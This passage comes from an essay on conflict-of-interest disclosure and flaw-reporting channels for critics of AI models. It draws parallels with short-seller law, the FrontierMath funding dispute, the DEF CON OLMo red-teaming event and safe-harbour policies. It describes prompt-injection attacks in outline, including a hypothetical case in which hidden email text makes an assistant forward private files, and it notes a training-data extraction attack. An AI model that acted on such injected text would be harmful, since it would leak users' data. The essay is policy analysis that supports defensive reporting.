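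The harder issue is what readers understood. Activist short sellers have closed positions quickly for years, and many professional investors knew it, so they may never have taken "we are short" to mean that the seller would stay short. But Left chose companies popular with small investors, who were less likely to know. A disclosure rule for AI critics will face the same differences in readers' knowledge, since a security engineer and a hospital manager will read "we develop safety tools" differently.

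Frank Zhang, an accounting professor at Yale, told Bloomberg that the verdict would scare short sellers into silence. Anders, Flodr and Holt (2026), in *DOJ Secures Securities Fraud Verdict Against Short Seller*, thought it was too early to tell whether it would. Their law firm advises large companies, and they point out that the verdict gives companies attacked by short sellers another tool.

### What European law requires

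Article 20 of the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation requires anyone who publishes an investment recommendation to take reasonable care to present the information objectively and to disclose their interests and conflicts of interest. A supplementary regulation from 2016 requires authors to identify themselves and separate facts from opinions. It also requires professional analysts, and others who present themselves as experts, to state whether they have a net long or short position above 0.5% of the company's share capital. They must also tell readers if they changed a draft after showing it to the company.

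The percentage threshold would rarely apply to critics who short the largest technology companies. Half a percent of a company worth $1 trillion is $5 billion, far more than an activist short seller is likely to bet. An author may still have to mention a smaller position as a conflict of interest, but has more room to decide how.

Another article of the regulation defines manipulation to include taking a position, commenting on the company in the media and profiting from the effect without properly disclosing the conflict. That seems to cover the Roku trade, where Left hid his position. It fits the Nvidia trade less well, because he had announced that he was buying, and neither article expressly requires critics to disclose the trades they plan.

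The EU also makes investors publish short positions above 0.5% of a company's shares, whether or not they criticise the company. *Flying Under the Radar* (Jank, Roling and Smajlbegovic, 2021) used confidential German data on smaller positions and found that many investors stopped just below the threshold. Compulsory publication therefore seems to reduce short selling, including by people who have found something wrong. In 2023 the US SEC adopted a more private system, under which large investment managers would report short positions to it confidentially. A dissenting commissioner warned in a statement on CLS Blue Sky Blog that publishing the data later would be "extraordinarily easy" and politically tempting.

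This evidence is mostly about investors who want to stay quiet. Someone who publishes a critique has already chosen to attract attention, so a disclosure duty that applies only to publishers should do less to discourage useful research.

### The 2020 petition and the short squeeze objection

In February 2020, 12 securities law experts asked the SEC for new rules on short sellers who publish. Coffee and Mitts (2020) drafted the request, *Petition for Rulemaking on Short and Distort*. The group wanted anyone who voluntarily announced a short position to disclose promptly, usually within 24 hours, that they no longer held it. They also wanted the SEC to confirm that closing a position soon after publishing could be fraud if the author hadn't specifically disclosed the plan to do so. A statement that the author might trade some day would not be enough in either case.

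Under the proposed safe harbour, a short seller could close its position without legal risk once the price had fallen to the valuation in its report. If a fund says $100 shares are worth $60, it could safely buy them back at $60 or less. If it plans to buy them back at $93, it should disclose that or give a less dramatic valuation. Viceroy's $0.00 valuation of AMD could never have qualified, because any price it paid to buy back shares would have been higher.

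The duty to update looks weak when applied to Left's trades. He sold his Nvidia options in under two hours, and by the next day the price had dropped back to $144. An announcement 24 hours later would have reached his followers too late to protect them. For fast trades, readers need to know the critic's trading plan when they read the report.

Coffee and Mitts explicitly rejected the claim, which people sometimes make, that the petition would force short sellers to hold their positions. They traced the idea to a separate paper by Mitts. A compulsory holding period would be dangerous because other traders could exploit it. Suppose a fund has sold 100,000 borrowed shares at $100 and everyone knows it can't close its position for a month. If rivals buy enough shares to push the price to $150, the fund is down $5 million and may run out of collateral. If it could have closed its position at $110,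 it would have lost only $1 million. This is called a short squeeze, and the prospect of one would deter honest funds as well as manipulators.

An exact disclosure could cause a milder version of the same problem. If a fund has to announce that it will buy 100,000 shares at $93, other traders will buy at slightly higher prices to get in first. Disclosure rules can avoid this by requiring only a rough size and date.

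The petition also shows how an accurate disclosure can be too vague. Its first footnote says that Mitts "has served as an expert" in manipulation cases involving short sellers, but not for which side. The Japan Times later reported that he had approached the property company Farmland Partners in August 2018, when it was fighting an anonymous critic. Farmland hired him and took him to a meeting with SEC officials. Other companies later hired him too, and he told the newspaper that he stopped consulting for short sellers' targets in April 2020, two months after the petition. An SEC reader would have learned much more from "companies attacked by short sellers have paid me".

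The SEC's *Comments on Request for rulemaking on Short and Distort* lists only two comments, one from Block and one from an association of investor relations staff. Left filed his own petition in January 2025. According to Dynamis LLP's *Andrew Left Petitions SEC for Regulatory Clarity to Protect Free Speech* (2025), he asked the SEC to specify when commentators may trade and whether a disclaimer can protect them. Left and the Short and Distort petitioners have opposite sympathies, but both complain that critics can't tell in advance what the law requires.

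| Rule or proposal | Existing position | Planned exit | Later exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 20 | Disclose it if it is a conflict of interest | No express duty | No express duty |
| US law, on the theory used against Left | No general duty, but no half-truths | Disclose it if a stated position or target price would otherwise mislead | Unsettled |
| Coffee and Mitts | Voluntary | Disclose a plan to leave quickly | Announce it within about a day |

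### Whether disclosure helps readers

Disclosure is supposed to let readers adjust for bias. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Students guessed how much money was in a jar of coins they saw briefly from a distance. An adviser who had examined the jar closely sent each student a suggested figure. Some advisers earned more when the student guessed accurately, and others earned more when the student guessed high. Half of the students whose advisers earned more from high guesses knew about that incentive.

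| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | about $16.50 | about $14 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| High guesses, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Students who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, by about $6 instead of $3. But their advisers had raised the figure by about $4, more than the extra $3 discount. The students' guesses became less accurate and they earned less. Advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, or because they felt freer to do so once the students had been warned.

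A vendor who writes "we sell a product that fixes this" could likewise feel entitled to an alarming headline. But the experiment left out much of what restrains critics in practice, because the students couldn't examine the jar themselves and the advisers had no reputation to protect. Koch and Schmidt (2010) found that experience and reputation changed the harmful effect. Church and Kuang (2009) found that disclosure reduced biased advice when people could also punish the adviser.

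Disclosure can also pressure the person who receives it. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people trusted an adviser less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, but were more likely to follow the advice, partly because refusing felt like an accusation. This pressure was weaker when someone else disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. A hospital manager should therefore read a written statement of a vendor's interests before the sales meeting.

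Readers may also discount good work too much. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and funding source. The doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when a company had funded the trial as when the government had, and they discounted rigorous trials as well as poor ones. But John and colleagues (2019) found that telling a medical journal's reviewers, who had whole papers to judge rather than summaries, about authors' conflicts of interest made no detectable difference to their ratings.

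The most encouraging result is from *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), which found that advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest did so more often when they would have to disclose it. AI critics might avoid one by turning down a fee that depends on their findings, or by not shorting a company they are about to criticise. This benefit doesn't depend on readers correctly adjusting their estimates for a disclosed conflict.

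### What AI critics have to disclose now

An uninvited critic who posts a finding about a chatbot on a personal website usually has no specific duty to disclose anything. Journals and some conferences have their own disclosure rules. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, requires accepted papers to include a declaration of funding and competing interests. But it hides both the declaration and the authors' names during peer review, so reviewers judge a paper about a company's model without knowing that its authors work for a competitor.

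Developers who sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to use independent outside evaluators in many cases and to include the evaluators' reports in the documents they send to the EU's AI Office. The code requires nothing of critics the developer didn't invite.

Some evaluators disclose more than anyone requires. METR says that it does not accept payment from AI developers for its evaluations, though developers have given it free access and computing credits. When it published its findings on OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it told readers that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. It added that this was not true of the other reports on its website. The note is a good model for outside critics, although METR's findings were not themselves an outside critique, since OpenAI cooperated.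 Readers learned from the note that OpenAI could have stopped publication, which they would not have learned from the phrase "in collaboration with OpenAI".

### How FrontierMath disclosed its funding too late

In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of several hundred extremely difficult mathematics problems. It reported that leading models from several companies solved fewer than 2% of them. One of those companies, OpenAI, had commissioned and paid for the problems, but the first version of the paper didn't mention it.

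Epoch added an acknowledgement on 20 December, the same day OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. When critics complained in January, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

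Besides the funding, readers needed to know that OpenAI, unlike its competitors, had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on them, and Epoch set aside a group of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public and got a score of about 10%. The December result came from a different version with more computing power and a different selection of problems, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. But readers in December had no way to judge how much OpenAI's access mattered, and the secrecy made innocent explanations harder to believe.

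Two sentences in the November paper would have prevented most of the trouble: "OpenAI paid for this benchmark and owns the problems it commissioned. It can see most of the solutions, and other developers can't." Epoch's contract barred it from publishing this disclosure. A conference that only asks authors to disclose what they are free to disclose would miss cases like this. It should refuse work whose authors can't name their funder. Authors who know the rule in advance can show it to the funder when they negotiate.

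### A model statement for AI critiques

The statement below has six items. The right-hand column shows how the invented vendor in the hospital example might complete it, with a share bet added for illustration.

| Item | What the critic states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Who paid, and whether any payment depends on the findings or on a share price | We paid for this study. Nobody's pay depends on the result. |
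| Competing products | Products, jobs, grants or investments that would benefit if readers believed the critique | We sell a filter for hospital chatbots. It brings in about 80% of our revenue. |
| Positions and planned trades | Direction, approximate size, orders already placed and expected closing date | Our chief executive has shorted between $100,000 and $1 million of the developer's shares, and has placed an order to close the whole position within a day. |
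| Access terms | The version tested, how the critic got access, and any limits on testing or publishing | We tested the March version through an ordinary paid account. The developer gave us no special access. |
| Review rights | Who saw the critique before publication, and whether they could change or stop it | We sent it to the developer two days early. It had no power to change it. |
| Tests not reported | Roughly how many other tests the critic ran, and how it chose which to publish | We tested 14 subjects and report one. We chose its 60 questions from 240 because an older version had failed them. |

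A hospital that read this disclosure statement would give the headline less weight before running any prompts. The statement should appear beside the main finding, because a reader who stops after the first page would miss it at the end.

The funding item has to cover conditional payment. MedSec's fee rose as St. Jude's share price fell. Harry Markopolos disclosed in his report on General Electric that a third party would pay him a percentage of its trading profits. Coffee and Mitts complained that he didn't disclose when that party would close its position. A critic who has already received a fixed fee has less to gain from a frightening conclusion, but may still hope for more work from the same client.

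Competing interests should include private shares, which many employees of AI developers own, and grants from a rival developer. The rule needs a minimum size for the interests it covers, because almost every pension fund now owns some Nvidia or Microsoft shares, and a list of every index fund would hide the interest that matters. Disclosing a vendor's approximate revenue from a product is useful because a filter that brings in 80% of the vendor's income gives it a stronger motive than one that brings in 2%.

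For trades, size ranges and approximate dates give readers most of what they need without inviting a short squeeze. The disclosure should cover options, bets in prediction markets on which company has the best model, and trades by anyone who knew about the critique in advance. A critic who has published a valuation but plans to close the position well before the price reaches it should say so. A critic who closes earlier than planned should announce it within a day. The announcement will come too late for the first readers, but it will help later ones, since critiques stay online for years.

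Disclosing the terms of access helps others repeat the test. It also shows whether the critic depends on the developer, since a critic who relies on early access may soften a finding to keep that access. For review rights, it matters whether the developer can only check facts or must also approve publication. Correcting a version number makes a critique more accurate, but a developer that can delete paragraphs might remove the main finding.

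The count of unreported tests may be the most useful item for AI, because it changes what the published number means. In the earlier example, testing 20 subjects instead of one raised the chance of getting an alarming result by luck from under 4% to about 54%. Researchers who try things casually and don't keep count can give a rough figure, since even "between 10 and 30" is enough to alert readers.

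Critics can lie about how many questions they ran, but they risk being caught. The developer often has records of the account's prompts and could show that a critic who claimed to have run 60 questions had run 6,000. It has no such records when the critic runs a downloaded model on its own computers. Being able to check these claims also tempts developers to search critics' accounts, so they should look only at the records they need for the check.

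Conferences, newspapers and buyers can ask for this statement without a new law. A conference can refuse a paper that lacks one, and a hospital can refuse to meet a vendor until the vendor has completed one. If a government demanded the statement from everyone who complained about a chatbot, the compelled-speech objection would be much stronger than in Left's case. A student who posts one strange answer should need to write only "no interests, one prompt."

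Anyone who defends the target should complete the same disclosure statement. An academic who calls a critique flawed may have a research grant from the developer, and a developer that responds with a new test has unreported results of its own.

### When a critic should be able to stay anonymous

Some of the people who know most about a model's faults have the strongest reasons not to sign a critique: employees of the developer, users who depend on their accounts, and researchers whose next grant might come from the company. A critic can face an expensive lawsuit even if the critique is accurate. The US Supreme Court also defended the tradition of anonymous dissent in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), when it struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets.

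The short-seller studies by Brendel and Ryans and by Mitts showed a mixed record on accuracy. In the Farmland Partners case, the critic's anonymity hid both an error and a financial interest. After Farmland sued, he admitted in 2021 that key statements in his article were wrong and agreed to pay the company more than he had made from it.

Readers usually need to know a critic's interests more than the critic's name. A newspaper, journal or lawyer could check the critic's identity, employment and trading records, then publish a statement such as "the author works for a competing developer and has no position in the target's shares". Conference organisers who use anonymous review already know who wrote each paper, and they could show reviewers the authors' interests without their names.

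Even a description that leaves out the critic's name can identify them. If only four people at a rival company had access to an unreleased model, "works for a rival and used the unreleased version" narrows the critic to one of those four. The intermediary should be able to use a broader description, and should tell readers when it does. Legal protection for researchers would reduce the need for anonymity, but it wouldn't help an employee who expects to be quietly passed over for promotion.

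Anonymity matters least when the critic publishes a prompt that anyone can run, and it is hardest to justify when the critic is betting on the share price. Seeking Alpha makes pseudonymous authors disclose their positions, but readers can't tell whether the disclosures are true. An anonymous critic who trades should at least give an intermediary their brokerage records before publication, including any order to close the position.

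## Building a channel for outside critiques

A critic who finds a fault in an AI model often doesn't know where to send it. At the Stanford HAI workshop, Nicholas Carlini gave the example of a flawed model that other companies build into their products. The flaw affects all of those companies, but the critic may not know who they are.

A reporting channel gives critics an agreed process for publishing their findings. Its designer has to decide who may submit a report, what it must contain, who receives it, how long the target has to respond, who settles disputes and what gets published. The designer also has to protect critics from legal action by the target, or few critics will use the channel.

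### Who may submit a report

The channel should accept reports from anyone, including rivals, vendors and investors. A rule against self-interested critics would have excluded Cohere's findings about Chatbot Arena.

OpenAI's network of outside testers is much more selective. Johnson (2026), in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, reports that OpenAI vets applicants, commissions the tests and chooses who does them. That may produce good work, but OpenAI has no reason to pick its harshest critics.

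Some critics will report only if they can stay anonymous. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security agencies and public databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports.

An open channel will attract weak reports. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an event at the DEF CON conference in Las Vegas in August 2024, where hackers spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The 495 participants submitted 200 reports, and reviewers sent most of them back at the first stage. The most common problem was that a hacker had found only a single prompt that made the model misbehave, which wasn't enough to show that it failed systematically.

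The reviewers coped by doing the easy checks first and giving a full review only to reports that passed. They also explained their rejections, which kept one security engineer involved. He began with single prompts and was annoyed when the reviewers rejected them, but after several conversations he produced some of the best evidence at the event.

McGregor and colleagues also recommend filtering submissions by the submitter's past success, as the bug-reporting platform Bugcrowd does for its clients. Using that record only to decide whose reports get read first would be safer, because a newcomer's accurate report would wait longer but still be read.

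### What a flaw report must contain

A flaw report is a structured description of a fault that lets someone else reproduce it. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise a proposal by 34 authors for a standard one. It would include:

- the system and the time of the test
- a description of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it
- the policy that the behaviour violates
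- how often the bad output appears when someone uses relevant prompts
- tags that help the developer decide what to fix first.

A critic with a stake in the outcome should attach the disclosure statement from the previous section. The critic should also say whether the finding is already public or soon will be, since that determines how fast the developer has to act. In the survey, only the forms from Google and CERT, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, included this question.

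The best protection against selective reporting is a complete log. At DEF CON the software recorded every prompt and every answer, so participants couldn't submit only the model's failures. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments didn't match the data. Critics who test a model at home can keep a similar log, though the people running the channel may have to trust that it is complete.

Long forms discourage people from reporting flaws, and short ones leave out details that developers need. The forms in the survey ranged from 7 fields to 53. FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built, has six required fields and up to 30 in all. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone malicious could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Their answers determine which other questions appear. If they answer yes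 to the last question, the system directs them to the proper authorities, because even sending the evidence could be a crime.

A minimum failure rate also keeps out weak reports, but it can keep out serious ones too. OpenAI (2026) pays for reports of hidden text hijacking one of its AI agents, but only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. An attack that worked 10% of the time wouldn't qualify, but a criminal who sent it to 10,000 people could expect about 1,000 successes. The threshold should depend on how much damage one successful attack does.

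### Who receives the report

A flaw in one model often exists in similar models from other companies. But Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, so a critic who wants every affected company to know has to fill in a separate form for each.

A critic using FLARE-AI fills in one form and chooses which of dozens of developers, agencies and databases to send it to. The system doesn't store the report, so there is less data to steal. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, and several organisations have promised to connect to it. Its creators have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

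Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center, a central body that would receive reports and route them to everyone who could help fix the flaw. It could also hold the parties to a deadline. Cohen and Sherrets explain in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that the 34 authors included staff from HackerOne, a company that runs reporting programmes for developers. HackerOne could gain customers if developers adopt the proposal, which is a reason to want evidence from people who don't sell these services.

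Rival developers may also worry that discussing flaws together would break competition law. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a proposed American bill meant to remove that worry for legitimate AI security work. In the meantime, a central body would help because each developer could discuss flaws with it instead of with competitors.

### How long the target has before publication

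*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) reports that a team including Google researchers found a way to make ChatGPT output its training data, told OpenAI privately, and waited the usual 90 days before publishing.

A long wait before publishing a critique makes sense if publication would help attackers. But if a chatbot gives bad advice about drug combinations, publishing the problem doesn't help attackers, and patients are safer once their pharmacists know about it. The developer then needs only enough time to check the facts, perhaps ten working days.

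A target can also use the notice period to stall. The deadline should run from the day the channel receives the report, and publication should follow automatically when it expires. Only the coordinator should be able to extend the deadline, and the published record should include the reason. Anthropic's disclosure policy, as Johnson describes it, supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to coordinate the timing with the company. Without a fixed limit, a critic can't tell how long that might take.

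The target may also use the time to prepare its publicity. This does little harm if it produces a detailed reply that readers can check, but it is worse if the target publishes its own version first. Any agreement to stay quiet should therefore bind both sides. If the developer briefs journalists early, the critic should be free to publish at once.

As in the St. Jude case, investors will often refuse to delay publication, because keeping a short position open costs money. The channel can't force them to wait, but it can offer them independent confirmation on the day they publish. Meanwhile, the target's staff would know something that could move the share price, and they should not trade on it.

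### Who settles disputes

Under Cattell and colleagues' proposal, the developer first checks whether the critic's examples support the claim. It then decides whether the behaviour is a flaw, which the proposal defines as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. If the developer rejects the report for any reason, the critic can appeal to an independent panel.

The panel can look at evidence that the developer won't show the critic. For example, the developer might say that the critic's prompts are nothing like those of real users. The panel could compare the prompts with confidential usage records and publish only its conclusion.

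Under this definition, the developer writes the statement of intent and scope, so it could avoid most complaints by declaring its chatbot unsuitable for medical questions even while millions of people ask it medical questions. Cattell and colleagues address this with a "common use" clause, which brings a use within scope once enough people have adopted it, whatever the developer intended.

McGregor and colleagues planned to try out an independent panel at DEF CON, but in their account, the panel that made the decisions consisted of people responsible for OLMo's safety programme. Other staff helped participants put their case. The event therefore provides little evidence about how well an independent panel would work, or how developers would react when it ruled against them.

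The event did show why a panel should judge the whole product rather than the model alone. OLMo came with a separate filter for harmful requests. While processing the reports, reviewers found that the organisers had set up the filter more permissively than expected. Instead of blocking harmful requests, it instructed OLMo to refuse them, and OLMo didn't always do so.

### What the channel publishes

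The channel should publish every completed case, including those where the claim failed. Each entry needs the report, the critic's interests, the result of any independent test and the target's reply. If the flaw is still dangerous, the channel can withhold the prompts that exploit it.

This would gradually create the record that AI critics lack. Readers could look up how many of a vendor's reports an independent tester had confirmed, out of how many submitted. The channel's rules should define "confirmed" before each test, to avoid the generous matching that makes short sellers' confirmation rates hard to interpret. The record would still omit critiques that never went through the channel, and critics might submit only their safest claims.

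Cattell and colleagues also want the system to keep the test data and rerun it periodically, because a flaw fixed in one version can return in the next.

### Legal threats against critics

Developers' terms of service are the most immediate risk, since a developer can close a critic's account without going to court. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing works. He lost hundreds of dollars in fees. The paper withholds the details of most other cases to protect the researchers.

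American law also puts outside testers at risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation, and copyright law restricts bypassing technical protections. It is unclear how either applies to someone who tricks a chatbot with words. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI accused the newspaper of hacking ChatGPT to obtain its evidence. OpenAI was defending itself, but another developer could make the same accusation against a tester.

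Defamation suits over tests of AI models seem to be rare. The closest well-known cases involve X, the social network that now belongs to the same company as the AI developer xAI. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, over how it collected data for reports on hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024 and wrote that the suit was about punishing the group for its speech. X also sued Media Matters in 2023, after the group showed advertisements appearing beside extremist posts. X accused Media Matters of manipulating the site to get that result and of disparaging X's business. Media Matters laid off staff the following year, partly because of its legal costs.

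A critic can also receive a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, without being sued. In 2025, as part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised its plans to restructure, including the campaign group Encode. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind the groups. Their criticism concerned the company's structure rather than its models, but a subpoena could just as easily demand a tester's private messages. It could also require records from an intermediary that had checked an anonymous critic's identity, so intermediaries should keep as few records as they can.

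### What happened to companies that fought short sellers

In *Go Down Fighting*, Lamont (2012) studied 266 companies that threatened short sellers, took action against them or accused them of lying or breaking the law. Over the next year, the companies' shares trailed the market by about 2% a month, which compounds to roughly a fifth.

One of them was Solv-Ex, which claimed it could extract oil cheaply from tar sands. In February 1996 it urged shareholders to demand their paper share certificates. This would take the shares out of the lending market and might force short sellers to buy. The share price rose from $24.875 to $35.375 in under three weeks. Solv-Ex later hired private investigators and sued a short seller. It went bankrupt in 1997, and a court ruled in 2000 that it had defrauded investors.

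Lamont's explanation is that when companies fight short sellers, short selling becomes harder, so the shares stay overpriced until the truth slowly comes out. He mentions the possibility that companies fight because the accusations are true, but doesn't test it. Legal threats against AI critics could similarly leave buyers with too high an opinion of a model, and that opinion may not be corrected later, because few models have a share price of their own.

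More recently, Grizzly Research's *Defamation Lawsuits Against Activist Short Sellers And The Future Stock Performance* found that 24 of the 906 companies that short sellers targeted between January 2018 and August 2025 had sued. Grizzly is itself a short seller, and three of the lawsuits it counted were against Grizzly.

| Average return compared with the S&P 500, to August 2025 | |
|---|---|
| Companies that sued, from the report | −72.0% |
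| Companies that sued, from the lawsuit | −66.0% |
| Companies that did not sue | −29.4% |

Eight of these 24 lawsuits ended in a settlement or ruling in the company's favour and five were still undecided, so Grizzly Research's own data don't clearly support its conclusion that most were bluffs. A settlement may mean only that the critic ran out of money, but the 24 also include one by Farmland Partners, whose shares did badly even though its critic had admitted his errors. A lawsuit may therefore be a warning to investors without showing that the critic was right.

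### Safe harbours for good-faith testing

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects researchers who follow stated rules. Longpre and colleagues drafted two such promises for developers in their 2024 proposal. In the legal promise, the developer agrees not to sue over good-faith research, to treat it as authorised access and to waive any terms of service that forbid it. In the technical promise, the developer agrees to make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts and to offer an appeal if it suspends one by mistake. In return, researchers report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep the details of the flaws confidential for an agreed period.

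The legal protection depends on what people did, so criminals can't get it just by claiming to be researchers. Someone who stole customers' data or sold the attack has broken the rules and isn't protected.

This works less well for accounts, because a developer's monitoring software can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal during a test. Under the proposal, universities and nonprofits could approve researchers and give them traceable access, and would be responsible for any misuse. Independent researchers without a sponsor would still need the appeal process.

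The US Justice Department's definition of good-faith security research may also exclude critics with a financial interest. It covers access "solely" for good-faith testing and requires people to use the findings primarily to promote safety, so a vendor who tests a chatbot to sell a filter, or an investor who tests it before shorting the developer, might not qualify. A channel's rules should state that a declared financial interest is not bad faith in itself. Demanding money to keep quiet is bad faith, and HackerOne gives extortion as its example of research that a safe harbour doesn't cover.

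The developer should also not be the sole judge of whether a critic acted in good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved that decision for themselves. A safe harbour with that condition does little to reassure a critic whose findings have embarrassed the company.

### What developers and governments have adopted

In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed seven developers' policies and found that none fully protected outside testers. Protection has improved since then, but mostly for security research and for testers whom a developer has approved.

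| Who | What they have adopted | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A safe harbour extended in 2024 to academic safety research; a public safety reporting programme since March 2026 | The public programme excludes jailbreaks |
| Anthropic | A disclosure policy and a reporting programme that allows anonymity | Researchers may do only the minimum needed to prove a flaw |
| Google | A reporting programme for AI vulnerabilities | Harmful content goes through separate channels |
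| HackerOne | A standard safe harbour for AI research since January 2026 | Each client has to opt in |
| US Justice Department | A 2022 policy against prosecuting good-faith security research | May not cover tests for bias or harmful answers |
| California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut | Laws on developers of the most advanced models | No safe harbour for researchers |
| European Union | A code of practice that protects approved outside evaluators | Voluntary, and no help to uninvited critics |

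HackerOne (2026) says that clients who adopt its AI safe harbour agree not to sue researchers, to relax some terms of service and to support researchers if a third party pursues them. The protection covers only systems that the client owns or controls, so a company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model can't authorise tests of that model. HackerOne's equivalent for ordinary security research is switched on by default for new clients.

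The state laws may even make testing harder. Disclose.io, a project that promotes safe harbours, examined ten state bills in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). None of the bills makes researchers liable, but developers who have to plan for cyberattacks may, out of caution, refuse any request that looks like hacking, even from someone with permission to test the system. Disclose.io presents this as an inference and prefers Connecticut's law, which defines a cyberattack as unauthorised access.

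The EU's code comes closest to the channel described here. Developers who sign it promise not to retaliate against approved evaluators who follow the rules, and not to delay publication for more than 30 working days except in exceptional cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused.

### One report from receipt to publication

Suppose a vendor that sells a guardrail for AI office assistants reports that hidden text in an incoming email can make one developer's assistant forward private files. The vendor says the attack worked in 30 of 50 attempts and calls the assistant "the least secure on the market". The channel allows a delay of up to 90 days because criminals could use the details.

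| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The vendor submits the report and a full log, and declares that it sells a filter that blocks the attack. |
| 1 | A reviewer sees from the log that the vendor tried eight wordings and reported the most successful. The reviewer runs that wording ten times, and it works six times. |
| 2 | The channel sends the report and the declaration to the developer. It sends the attack to an independent laboratory without the vendor's name. |
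| 16 | The laboratory finds that the vendor's wording works in 29 of 50 attempts. It also writes 200 new messages of the same kind, and 24 of them work. On two rival assistants, 21 and 27 of the 200 work. |
| 17 | The channel warns both rivals. |
| 25 | The developer rejects the report as out of scope, because its instructions advise customers not to connect the assistant to email. |
| 39 | The panel learns from the developer's records that 40% of customers do so anyway. It rules that this is a common use. |
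| 60 | The developer releases a fix. |
| 65 | The laboratory repeats its tests. The original wording never works, and two of the 200 other messages do. |
| 79 | The channel publishes the case, after giving the rivals two more weeks to finish their own repairs. |

The reviewer tests the attack on day 1, before the developer hears about it, so that an unannounced fix can't make an accurate report look false. The laboratory doesn't know who sent the report, so the vendor's commercial interest can't influence its tests.

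The published entry confirms that the attack was real and that the vendor's best wording worked more than half the time, which matters because a criminal would also choose the best wording. But messages of this kind worked only 12% of the time overall, and rival models did about as badly. The entry therefore marks the claim "the least secure on the market" as unsupported and notes beside it that the vendor sells a filter.

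If the attack had failed all ten times on day 1, the reviewer would have had good reason to doubt the report, because an attack that works 60% of the time would fail ten times in a row only about once in 10,000 sets of ten attempts. The vendor would get ten working days to supply a missing setting or demonstrate the attack to the reviewer. If the attack still failed, the vendor could ask the laboratory to try. After a second failure, the channel would publish the claim as "not reproduced", with replies from the vendor and the developer, and add it to the vendor's record.

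An honest mistake should have no further consequences for the vendor, or cautious critics would stop reporting. If the log turned out to be fabricated, the vendor would lose the safe harbour and the developer could sue. The vendor could still publish the claim on its own website, but a hospital or bank could look up the failed test before buying the filter.

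## Paying critics and auditors without buying their conclusions

A reporting channel needs money for reviewers, a laboratory and an appeals panel, and critics need money to do the testing. Whoever pays influences what gets tested. There are seven common ways to fund scrutiny:

| Source of money | What it rewards | What it leaves unexamined | How people game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short position | Bad news that moves a share price soon | Private developers, and harms too small to affect the price | Overstating severity and covering early |
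| Bounty per confirmed flaw | Faults that are quick to find and prove | Slow research, and anything outside the bounty's scope | Sending many weak reports, or splitting one flaw into several |
| Whistleblower award | Inside evidence of an offence that carries a large fine | Harms that break no law | Sending speculative tips, or waiting while the fraud grows |
| Grant | Work that interests the funder | Subjects the funder would rather avoid | Promising novelty and skipping dull retests |
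| Subscription | Findings that subscribers can act on | Harm to people who don't subscribe | Raising frequent alarms to justify renewal |
| Fee from the target | Being hired again | Whatever the target leaves out of the contract | Shopping for a lenient auditor |
| Fee from a common pool | Finishing the assigned audit | Anything outside the standard test | Doing the minimum, or taking bribes |

Short positions, bounties and whistleblower awards pay critics only for bad news, and a fee from the company being examined tends to favour good news. A grant or a pooled fee can pay a tester even when a thorough search finds no problems, a result that is useful to a hospital choosing a chatbot.

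### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on pooled fees comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to test whether auditors would report more honestly if the plants no longer chose and paid them.

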